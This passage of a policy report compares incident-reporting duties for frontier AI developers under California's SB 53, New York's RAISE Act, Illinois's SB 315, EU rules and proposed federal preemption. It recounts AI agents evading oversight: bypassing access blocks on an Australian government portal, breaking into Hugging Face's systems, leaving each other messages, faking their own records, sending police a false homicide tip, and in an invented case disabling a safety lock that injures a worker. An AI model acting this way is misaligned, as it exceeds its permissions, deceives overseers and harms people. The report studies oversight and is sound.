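Cal OES can share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult if there are only one or two incidents, because few companies train models this large and readers could probably guess which one was involved. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries, not even the number received.

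Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, for example when a large developer fails to report an incident or send its summaries, or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General also receives reports from protected employees and must publish a separate anonymised summary of them each year.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. His office could uncover more than Cal OES can, since an attorney general can usually compel a company to produce documents. The investigation also means that a developer talking informally to Cal OES has to consider that the state may be investigating it.

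The California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine whom the law covers. One factor is whether outsiders can check that a company meets the definition. They mostly can't now, because only the company knows exactly how much computing it used for training.

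The California Department of Technology's instructions don't include the definition that caused the trouble in July, that of a critical safety incident. Public comments for the department's first review also closed on 1 June, almost six weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. Its January recommendations could bring more models under the law without making a similar attack any more likely to be reportable.

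### Changing the law

In September, Newsom's office was still defending SB 53 as signed, telling Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were by then calling for SB 53 to be stronger. Without the Legislature, Cal OES can adopt rules that let companies file certain federal reports in place of state ones, but it can't widen the definition of an incident.

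The simplest improvement would be to make developers report any event in which a model breaks into another organisation's systems, whatever the damage. A second would be to require reports of serious near-misses, which are voluntary under the October federal guidance. Either change would bring in more reports, which two people might struggle to read. A developer preparing to file in 2027 should check the current state code as well as the 2025 text, because several groups are pressing to amend the law.

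### Cal OES on the six steps

If OpenAI had wanted to notify California on Sunday 5 July, when it found that its agents had taken over an internal system, it could have done so securely through the portal. But the form would have required it to explain why the event qualified as a critical safety incident, and it probably didn't qualify. Cal OES is easy to reach about an incident that already meets the definition, but a company whose incident doesn't would do better to telephone Cal-CSIC.

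How the notice was sorted would have depended on who was on duty. Cal-CSIC deals with urgent cyberattacks, so its staff probably know how to recognise one and whom to call. But they didn't yet have finished procedures for AI incidents, and they might have seen a report of a takeover inside OpenAI's own network as a problem for OpenAI to handle.

The staff could have understood the stolen credentials and the movement between machines, but they might have had more trouble with the agents' behavior. Snow told lawmakers that the internal-use summaries would help his staff spot patterns that "threat actors may seek to exploit". That is a sensible use, but SB 53 also covers models that get around human oversight by themselves, with no threat actor involved. An official who reads the summaries mainly for weaknesses that criminals could use might overlook a line about agents leaving each other messages.

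Cal OES can do little to check what a company tells it. SB 53 doesn't give it the power to demand logs, test a model or interview staff, so it depends on the company's cooperation or on the Attorney General. The outside investigators used $400,000 in computing credits in August, which is almost two thirds of the yearly budget proposed for SB 53. When Lindsay said whom OpenAI was teaching about safer testing, he named the American and British testing centres but not Cal OES.

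Cal OES is best at passing warnings on. Snow said Cal-CSIC coordinates directly with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA, and the centres where state and federal officials share intelligence about threats. It also has access to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates cyber warnings among state and local governments. A report that AI agents were attacking water systems could quickly reach the people who need it.

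The rules are less clear for a private victim. The law doesn't list companies under attack, other states or foreign governments as recipients. Cal-CSIC could presumably still call a company like Hugging Face and tell it to check its servers, since it normally helps organisations with break-ins, but staff might hesitate to share what the developer had written. The list also omits internal-use summaries, so Cal OES has no explicit permission to show them to CAISSI, whose specialists could probably make the best use of them. SB 53 also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

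The internal-use summaries are the most promising part of the record. If each large developer sends one every few months, Cal OES will have a series that no other American office is entitled to receive. An official could compare what OpenAI told the state about its agents in the spring with what investigators found in August. That depends on OpenAI having sent a summary and on one of the two people hired for the job having time to read it.

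## The New York and Illinois offices

California's emergency office had almost a year of practice by December 2026, while New York and Illinois had none because their laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers three days instead of 15 to report one. It also requires the largest developers to register with the state and pay for the office that supervises them. Illinois adds a requirement for independent audits.

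### How New York narrowed its law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity".

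The amendments changed what companies must report and who receives it. Under the original Act, as JD Supra summarised it, developers would have had to tell the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services about any event that caused critical harm or raised the risk of it, including autonomous behaviour by a model and failures of control. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description fairly well. Under the final text, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), and the attack would raise the same doubts as in California.

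The amendments also delayed the Act's start. The original would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law, but the amended text, which the New York State Senate published as bill S. 8828, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Summaries written before the amendments are therefore unreliable for anyone preparing to file. One by the law firm Jones Walker, for example, lists unauthorised use of a model among the reportable events and describes a ban on retaliating against employees who report, but the amended Act contains neither.

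### When the 72 hours begin

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose an engineer finds at nine on Monday morning that a deployed model has been switching off its monitoring and hiding the evidence, and the company's lawyers take until Friday to agree that this is a critical safety incident. If the engineer's evidence already justified a reasonable belief, the report was due at nine on Thursday morning.

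A court would probably not read "or" as letting a company count from the later of the two moments, because the second trigger would then have almost no effect. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation, and to record when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when they decided.

The Act doesn't say whose knowledge counts as the company's. This could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where on-call staff knew on 27 June what the agents were doing but thought it too minor to stop the test. Because the second trigger depends on the facts, not on what staff concluded from them, a New York official could argue that the reporting period had started anyway.

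New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for life-threatening incidents. Telling the police doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state, according to the office's web page, which Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) summarises.

Three days is manageable because the report can be as short as California's, and the Act doesn't require a fuller one later.

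| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer gives in writing | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
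| What the office may share with other governments | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Office's annual reports begin | 2027 | 2028 |

DFS guidance makes the internal-use summaries due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review. The first could be due on 30 January 2027, for the last quarter of 2026, or on 30 April, for the first quarter in which the law applies. A large developer should ask the office which date it expects.

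### Registration, fees and penalties

From 1 January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. As in California, "large" means having more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and main owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers have not filed.

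The most useful part of the statement for an official, and probably the least noticed, is the list of contacts. Each company must name a first, second and third contact to answer questions from the office or other government bodies. With such a list, an official could have questioned every large developer on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the attack. No other office in this comparison is legally entitled to one.

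Large developers also pay for the office, because DFS will divide the full cost of administering the Act among them. If the office cost $10 million a year, as much as Congress appropriated for CAISSI, and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could qualify.

The Attorney General holds most of the enforcement power and can sue a large developer for much the same failures as in California, including failure to transmit a required document. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's enforcement authority as broad, but the office itself can impose only narrow penalties. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one, and recover unpaid fees. A company that never registered would owe $365,000 a year, which is too little to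 secure compliance without the larger penalties available to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could argue that an unregistered company has also failed to transmit a required document.

Smaller frontier developers don't register, but they must report critical safety incidents. As in California, the Act sets no fine for those that fail to report them.

### Rules the office could write

New York's office, unlike California's, can adopt rules to carry out the Act, and it may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act mentions information after an incident, sharing plans, and sending safety frameworks to the office. So DFS could require a second, fuller report with a root cause, the safeguards in force and the number of agents involved, which neither state now requires.

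The office's power to require reports of near-misses is less certain. The Act's examples are open-ended ("including but not limited to"), which helps the office. But the legislature deliberately replaced a broad definition of an incident with a narrow one, and a company could argue that a rule covering escapes that hurt nobody would restore what lawmakers removed. DFS would have a stronger case if it asked companies to include near-misses in the internal-use summaries they already have to send.

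The office could also propose changes in its annual report to the governor and legislative leaders. Like California's, that report will include anonymised information about incidents. Since these reports start in 2028, the public may wait a year or more to learn whether anyone has filed.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab summarise a policy memo that responds to New York's regulation. They argue that a threshold based on training computation overlooks AI agents, and that a better test would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. No developer would be monitoring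 such a worm, so nobody would be in a position to report it.

The office can't fix this by rule, because the training threshold is in the statute, but it could recommend that the legislature change it. It could act on other suggestions in the memo now. Matias and Zhang want common standards for reporting and analysing incidents. They also want reporting to cost companies less, because they think the Act gives some companies reasons to avoid it. They warn that models trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial and reward) have incentives to mislead investigators. The agents that faked entries in their own records at OpenAI are a good example. Matias and Zhang's summary says the law requires regular audits, but the amended Act doesn't.

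### Why a financial regulator

DFS supervises banks and insurers. State officials said that putting the AI office there would build on what the department already had, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). The best argument for the choice is that the department already receives urgent reports from companies that are reluctant to send them. Its cybersecurity regulation has required banks and insurers to report serious incidents within 72 hours for years, and Jones Walker says the department has a reputation for enforcing the regulation aggressively. Staff who run that system know how to log a confidential notice, follow up on a late one and recognise when lawyers have removed the useful details from a report.

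DFS has also built a specialist team before. A senior official told the New York State Assembly that the department tripled the staff regulating virtual currency companies in the four years from 2022, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. Like AI, cryptocurrency was a technical field in which companies knew far more than their regulator. But regulating it was much closer to the department's usual work than dealing with a model that hides its behavior from its developers, and an office that needs four years to grow would miss a lot in AI.

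A third advantage is that DFS already advises banks on risks, and banks are obvious targets for an AI agent that can break into networks. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top New York regulator, presumably DFS, urged banks and insurers to consider updating their risk assessments when powerful new models appear.

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) is a financial regulator with no particular knowledge of pathogens, chemical weapons or AI behaviour. The original Act would have sent reports to the state's emergency division, whose main job is handling disasters. DFS would have to call that division or the police if an incident endangered lives. Companies may also be guarded with DFS because of its record of penalties. California separated the officials who read reports from the lawyers who sue, whereas New York's office must consider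 sending each report to the Attorney General where appropriate.

The AI office will have other work. When Hochul proposed it in January, Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) described a body that would enforce a set of state AI laws. The state's recent AI laws cover companion chatbots and chatbots used by children, which will probably produce far more complaints than frontier models.

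DFS seems a reasonable choice to run a system that depends on deadlines, confidentiality and follow-up questions, but a poor one for handling emergencies. The arrangement will work if the office hires people who understand models. DFS can't supply that expertise from its existing staff.

### What existed in early December 2026

| | Position a few weeks before the law takes effect |
|---|---|
| Name | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) |
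| Head | Marc Gilman, deputy director; no director appears to have been announced |
| Posts | Gilman was the first full-time hire, in September; no public adverts for technical staff were apparent |
| Budget | No published figure; large developers will pay |
| Reporting channel | Online portal, open for registration since 10 November |
| Rules | No draft apparent; some guidance on filing |
| Public comments | None apparent, as there was no draft to comment on; the Cornell memo is the nearest thing |

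*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes Gilman as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That is good experience for setting up a filing system and writing rules, but not for reading a transcript of an AI agent attacking a server, so the next few hires matter a great deal.

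Companies first use the portal to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, although the statute specifies the daily penalty.

The Attorney General's office was also recruiting. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 17 November Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, to be led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her Economic Justice Division. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and help investigators elsewhere in the office. James had already publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September. The amended RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, so an engineer who wants to use the portal should first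 check what protection other state laws offer.

The state is building technical expertise elsewhere. On 10 November, the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with about 80 researchers from around the state. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University as interim directors. The center will use computers owned by Empire AI, a $500 million public-private consortium, and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

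A federal challenge could still disrupt this. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order announcing a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Until a court or Congress blocks the RAISE Act, developers should plan to comply.

### A notice on New Year's Day

The law takes effect on Friday 1 January, a public holiday. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident at noon that day must report it by noon on Monday 4 January, so the first possible reporting period spans a holiday weekend. That is a fair test of the office, because OpenAI's alerts last summer also came at weekends.

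The developer should have no trouble delivering the notice, because the law names the office, a secure portal exists, and a large developer will already have registered there. As in California, members of the public can report too, and the Act sets no deadline for reviewing submissions.

The DFS office has published no criteria for sorting notices by urgency and no arrangement for weekends, so nobody outside DFS can yet judge how it would prioritize them. If the department has duty staff who handle cybersecurity reports from banks, they could also take these notices, but they would need instructions for incidents that involve no attacker.

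There is also little basis for judging whether the office would understand the notice. It had one known full-time employee in September and has announced no technical hires since, so it would need outside help, most obviously from the researchers at Binghamton. Morrisett told CBS News, in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, that he wanted to work on preventing agents from escaping their sandboxes (closed test environments), which was the problem in July.

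But the center's researchers may not be allowed to see the notice. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. The office may share reports with "other governmental entities". A state university might count as one, but many of the center's experts work for private universities such as Cornell and Columbia. The Act also restricts internal-use reports to people authorised to see them. DFS could solve this by appointing a few of the researchers as advisers before the first case.

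The office has little power to check what a company tells it. DFS can examine the banks it supervises, but the RAISE Act gives the office no right to inspect an AI developer, test its model or demand an agent's logs. It can call the three contacts and ask questions. A rule requiring information after an incident would make some answers compulsory. An investigation by the Attorney General could go further, but it would turn a conversation into a legal dispute.

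Judging by the published texts, New York has the best legal basis of the three states for passing a notice on. The office may choose to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental bodies, and CAISSI is an obvious candidate. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that an existing platform for financial regulation could carry the reports securely to other states, which would be a benefit of using DFS. The Act doesn't mention sharing with a private victim. If the target were a bank, DFS could warn it through its normal supervision, but it has no comparable link to a company like Hugging Face.

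The Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. For reports on internal use, the exemption cites section 1421, although the duty to send these summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but companies may ask DFS to clarify it before they write anything candid.

The office has no records yet, so their quality can't be judged either. By the end of 2027 it could hold up to four quarterly summaries from each large developer, along with ownership details that no other recipient collects. People will be able to search the summaries by kind of test or by the safeguards in force only if the form has fields for them, which DFS can still add by rule.

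### What is settled in Illinois

Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which The Paypers and Infobae report will take effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble those of California and New York, but it also requires independent audits of safety compliance. The Paypers doesn't name the agency that will receive incident reports, give the deadline for filing them or identify who will read the audits. A developer should get these details from the enacted text, and shouldn't assume that California's or New York's deadline applies. The date of the first audit needs checking separately, because it may be well after the law takes effect.

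The recipient in Illinois is not known, so it is not possible to judge how the state would receive, sort, understand, pass on or record a notice. Checking is the one step where Illinois could do better than California and New York, because an auditor working inside a company can read records that officials in those states have no right to demand.

A compliance audit normally measures a company against its own commitments and the law. OpenAI could have passed one in June if its framework didn't mention agents leaving each other messages, and failed one if the framework promised to isolate them and the auditor looked at the right test. The audits would help an official judge a risk notice only if the state received the full findings or could question the auditor. If companies only had to publish a summary, the official would learn no more from it than the public could.

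## Reporting one event to several governments

From January 2027, a frontier developer may have to report a single accident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and officials in Washington and London want to hear about it too. The forms require many of the same facts. But the laws differ in their deadlines, when those deadlines start, and which events they cover, so a company that has prepared for one law can still fail to comply with another.

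### One injury in Rotterdam

In this invented case, a large frontier developer in San Francisco sells an AI agent in the United States, Britain and the EU, and has signed the EU's code of practice. A warehouse in Rotterdam uses the agent to schedule maintenance. On Thursday 28 January 2027 the agent switches off a safety lock, against its instructions, to finish a job sooner. A conveyor starts while a worker is clearing it, and he loses two fingers. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February one of the developer's engineers reads the agent's logs and sees what it did.

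The state laws cover a loss of control that causes bodily injury, and the EU's definition covers serious harm to a person's health, so the event is most likely reportable in all four places. A company would be taking a large risk if it didn't report the event on the grounds that one disobedient agent isn't a loss of control.

| Place | Who receives the notice | Due | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (must) | Cal OES | Tuesday 16 February (15 days) | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use |
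| New York (must) | The DFS office | 9 a.m. San Francisco time, Thursday 4 February (72 hours) | The same four items |
| Illinois (must) | The recipient named in SB 315 | Probably Thursday 4 February (72 hours) | As SB 315 sets out |
| EU (must) | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, Dutch authorities | Tuesday 16 February (15 days) | The harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, with the root cause to follow |
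| Washington (may) | CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | No legal deadline, though the Super Intelligence Force demands immediate disclosure | The developer decides |
| London (may) | UK AISI | None, unless the pending cyber bill creates one | The developer decides |

Fischer and Presta report the Illinois deadline and say that SB 315 defines an incident essentially as the other two states do. The company should check the enacted text to see when the 72 hours begin.

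An earlier deadline applies if other customers are running the same agent on similar machines, because the incident then poses an imminent risk of serious injury. California and New York then give the developer 24 hours, until 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 February, to tell a suitable authority, probably the police or workplace safety inspectors in each place where a machine could hurt someone.

The injury happened in the Netherlands, but that probably doesn't affect the American reports. California and New York both require a report of "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and neither reporting clause mentions where the injured person was. It is less clear whether the EU would expect a report if the same accident had happened in Ohio. In its November letters, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic which of their incidents took place in Europe, so officials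 seem to think location matters.

The developer could write one short report by Thursday and send it to both California and New York. Both states let a company amend its report later, so the developer would gain little by waiting until the 16th to send California's copy. Reporting to the EU takes more work, because the code also requires regular updates and a final report.

### When the clocks start

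All the dates in the table run from 1 February because the example is simple. Suppose instead that the warehouse manager had emailed the developer's support desk on the morning of Friday 29 January to say that the lock was off and that the agent might have done it.

New York's 72-hour period can start from a reasonable belief as well as a formal determination, so an official could argue that the email started it. The report would then have been due on the morning of Monday 1 February, at about the time the engineer opened the logs. California's period starts from "discovering" the incident, so the company would have a better argument there that it started on Monday. Under the EU's code, the period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a customer's suspicion may not establish that.

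The safest practice is to count reporting deadlines from the first message that links the model to the harm and to record the hour of that message, since New York's deadline can fall in the middle of a day.

### Events that count in one place only

Small changes in the details of an event change which offices must be notified. California and New York share a column below because their definitions match. The EU column assumes the developer has signed the code.

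| Change to the story | California and New York | EU | October federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker only sprains a wrist | Must report | Probably no report, because the harm isn't serious | Voluntary report |
| Nobody is hurt, but the agent breaks into the warehouse's payroll system | No report | Report within 5 days | Voluntary report |
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days | A cybersecurity incident, which may have to go to CISA |
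| An outsider tricks the agent into switching off the lock | Doubtful | Probably must report | Not a control incident |
| The developer trained the model with 5 × 10^25 operations | No duty | Must report | Voluntary report |

The payroll case is the closest to what happened at Hugging Face. The company would have to tell Brussels about an American model's break-in, while the American offices would hear only if it chose to tell them. The last case could be common, because the EU's training threshold is a tenth of California's.

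A developer that decides it doesn't have to report an event to one government should record why, because its report to another may later be used as evidence against that decision.

### Letting a federal standard replace state reports

California and New York both expected that Congress or a federal agency might one day require similar reports. Each law lets its state office adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. To qualify, the federal text must:

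- set standards for incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter
- aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk

The federal text doesn't have to provide for any report to the state. A developer that wants to use the federal standard as a substitute declares this to the state office. Meeting that standard then counts as meeting the state's reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates state law. The office must withdraw the federal text's designation if the text stops qualifying.

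Under the text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer that files with the federal government under a designated standard has met its duty to report incidents to California, so Cal OES might never see the report unless a federal agency passes it on. In New York, by contrast, a developer using the substitute must send the DFS office a copy of any incident report at the same time as it sends the original to federal authorities, according to IRMI, a publisher of guidance on risk and insurance. The developer doesn't have to write a second report.

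In both states, large developers would still have to send their quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, because the substitute covers only incident reports.

Neither state appears to have designated a federal standard, and there is no obvious candidate. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report an AI agent's escape, and the New York office had published no draft rules by early December. A report to CAISI therefore may not satisfy either state.

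The October guidance on control incidents could qualify in form, because both laws accept guidance documents, but its content probably falls short. It sets no fixed number of days for reporting, and its definition of a control incident leaves out events that an attacker directs. If a state did designate it, a developer that had chosen it as a substitute would break state law by ignoring it, even though the guidance itself is voluntary.

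New York's three-day deadline also makes its test harder to pass. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June gave developers 15 days to report, which would have matched California's deadline but not New York's.

### Proposals to override the state laws

Congress could go further and override state reporting duties altogether. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

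*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, and it would shorten the deadline. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The bill drops New York's other trigger, the company's own determination, which would remove an argument for delaying a report until lawyers finish their review. Developers would still have to report life-threatening incidents to law enforcement within 24 hours.

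The bill would also count more events as critical safety incidents. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the theft of a model's weights and loss of control, without requiring an injury for either. The Hugging Face attack would be much more likely to qualify under the bill than it is in California.

Section 9 would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could argue that "new" exempts laws already in force, but Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. The bill does not give Cal OES or DFS that option, so in California the reports would go to the attorney general, who can sue, an arrangement that state lawmakers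 abandoned in 2025.

For the Rotterdam accident, the July bill would replace the three state reports with one federal report, due on 4 February. It wouldn't change the reporting required in Brussels.

The lawmakers who wrote the bill no longer agree on this clause. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changes it to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. A floor could still displace much of the state reporting law, because California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours and all three states' definitions are narrower than the bill's. States could then pass stricter laws, but somebody would have to decide whether a law with a shorter deadline and a narrower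 definition was more protective overall.

Supporters of a single rule want to spare companies from following many. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. This argument is much stronger for rules on chatbots or age checks than for incident reports, because the state laws on incident reports cover only companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those companies can afford to send the same page to three offices.

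On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year override, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states keep control of matters such as fraud and children's online safety. Under that division, reports about frontier models would go to the federal government. Yet his Utah proposal, which he plans to bring back, would require AI companies to report incidents, so the number of states receiving reports may grow before Congress reduces it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts.

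The administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the executive order of December 2025, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, none of which is a statute. Congress has been reluctant to override state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. A developer should therefore prepare to report to all three states in 2027 and watch the rewritten bill.

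### When no office is named

Most governments and city agencies have no designated recipient for risk notices. Two cases from 2026 show what happens when an AI agent gets into their systems.

In the first case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. On 18 June it got around repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of the government's Medicare statistics service, according to the public AI Incident Database. Australian officials said the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server.

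OpenAI discovered the break-in in August but didn't tell the Australian government until September, when it emailed an inbox for general public enquiries. The company later apologised and, Fischer and Presta report, admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A hearing took place in October, about four months after the break-in.

An email to a public inbox is a poor way to deliver a security warning, because the staff who open it may not understand it or know whom to forward it to. Even without an AI law, Australia probably had a better address, since its national cyber security centre takes reports of break-ins. OpenAI could also have telephoned the agency that runs the portal. The delay did more damage than the choice of address. New York's short form, which can be amended later, is a sensible way to handle a company that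 wants to understand everything before it reports anything.

Australia has been setting up an AI Safety Institute. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the institute the job of monitoring and testing AI, sharing information about risks and harms, and advising regulators, who remain responsible for acting. The institute would be a natural office to receive the next notice, but it would need a published address and someone to check the messages sent there.

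In the second case, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. They had no practical way to discover that it was false themselves, because a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person. Officers could have spent part of those two months investigating a homicide that never happened.

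| Case | Event | Company noticed | Affected organisation heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | September |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |
| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |

The Australian government waited because OpenAI was slow to notice the event and then slow to report it. In Philadelphia, nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew about the event. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting by about a month and the Philadelphia delay by perhaps a week, but neither event would have met the state definitions because nobody was hurt.

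None of the deadlines in the Rotterdam example limits how long a company may take to notice an incident. Lawmakers can't sensibly fine a company for failing to report what it doesn't know, but they can ask how thoroughly it looks for incidents. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and an outside auditor would check every year that they follow the methods they publish. For cases like Philadelphia, that check would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

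Outside testers lengthen the reporting chain. An outside organisation was running the test in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems. Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. A contract between a developer and a testing company should state who contacts the victim.

### Whether the offices tell each other

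The laws permit some sharing of notices between offices but require almost none, so a developer generally cannot rely on one office to pass its notice to the rest.

Both Cal OES and the New York office may pass incident reports to federal agencies. New York's law suggests reasons to do so, including the severity of the incident, continuing risk and the need to coordinate. It is also less strict than California's about the dangers of sharing, because the New York office may consider trade secrets and national security but doesn't have to.

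When New York shares a report, the report stays exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but a federal agency or another state would apply its own rules. A developer worried about publication should ask the New York office to agree on confidentiality terms with the other agency before it shares anything sensitive.

New York's phrase "other governmental entities" isn't limited to American ones, so DFS could perhaps share a report with British or EU authorities. It might be reluctant to, because a new state office would be sending an American company's confidential report abroad only months after the White House asked developers to keep new models from the British institute.

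Governments exchange information across the Atlantic mostly through their testing bodies. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing models, and UK AISI coordinates an international network that includes testing bodies from the United States, the EU and Australia. These contacts were set up to compare test methods. No published agreement among the EU, Britain and the United States appears to require any of them to pass a company's incident report to the others.

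The AI Office might also hesitate to send a company's report to UK AISI or CAISI, even under a confidentiality arrangement. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information under such arrangements with regulators outside the EU, but neither body is a regulator.

Suppose a warehouse in Leeds runs the same agent as the one in Rotterdam. The developer reports to the Office in Brussels on 16 February, and the Office may tell the Dutch authorities. Neither would have to tell the UK government, and UK AISI could learn about the lock from a newspaper. The developer has a list of its customers, so it can warn the Leeds warehouse on 1 February and call UK AISI the same day.

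A company that reports an event to several governments should base every report on a single dated chronology, with times in one time zone, and record which version each office received. If its reports to Albany and Brussels give different dates for the same event, officials who notice will want to know why.

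## How offices without technical staff can get expertise

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer sends a one-page risk notice to a state office with two staff, neither of whom has ever tested an AI model. The developer reports that a model still in development has crossed the company's internal threshold for cyber attack, and gives three test scores.

The two officials can log the notice, confirm that it arrived and ask the company whether anyone is in immediate danger, but they can't judge whether the model is slightly better than the last one or the first that could break into a company's computer systems by itself.

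### Three scores on one page

| Score in the notice | What an untrained reader would probably conclude | What a specialist would ask |
|---|---|---|
| 94% on a multiple-choice exam about computer security | The model is an expert hacker | Does a good score on this exam predict any ability to break into a system? |
| 25 of 40 hacking exercises solved | The model is a fairly good hacker | How many of the 15 failures were refusals? |
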